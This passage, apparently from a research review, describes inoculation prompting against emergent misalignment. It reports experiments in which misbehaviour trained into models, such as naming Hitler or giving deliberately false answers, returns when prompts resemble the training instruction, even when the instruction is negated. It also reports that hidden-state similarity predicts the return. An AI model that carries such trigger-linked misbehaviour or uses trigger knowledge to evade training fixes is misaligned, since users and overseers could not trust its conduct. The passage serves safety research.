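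Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models, after MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Their own results show how the behaviour can return. They trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction at test time, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers. After excluding one model in which the method failed, the researchers restored the training instruction, and the other nine gave the name nearly every time. Some models also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

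The model seems to have linked the bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the training prompt, including in their wording. If it had learned to misbehave only on request, the opposite instruction should not trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had the same problem when it tried to make bad behaviour depend on an invented token, because negating the instruction or replacing the token with English synonyms often still triggered it.

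Two changes to the training data reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When the instruction was restored after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them and 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning. The reasoning may work like a longer statement of motive, since it can include the fact that the user wants a wrong answer.

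It is difficult to predict from a prompt's wording alone whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most effective at doing so put the model into an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity between these states predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. Distance between activations similarly predicted bad answers in Li and colleagues' experiments. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and doesn't establish that the similar state causes the behaviour to return.
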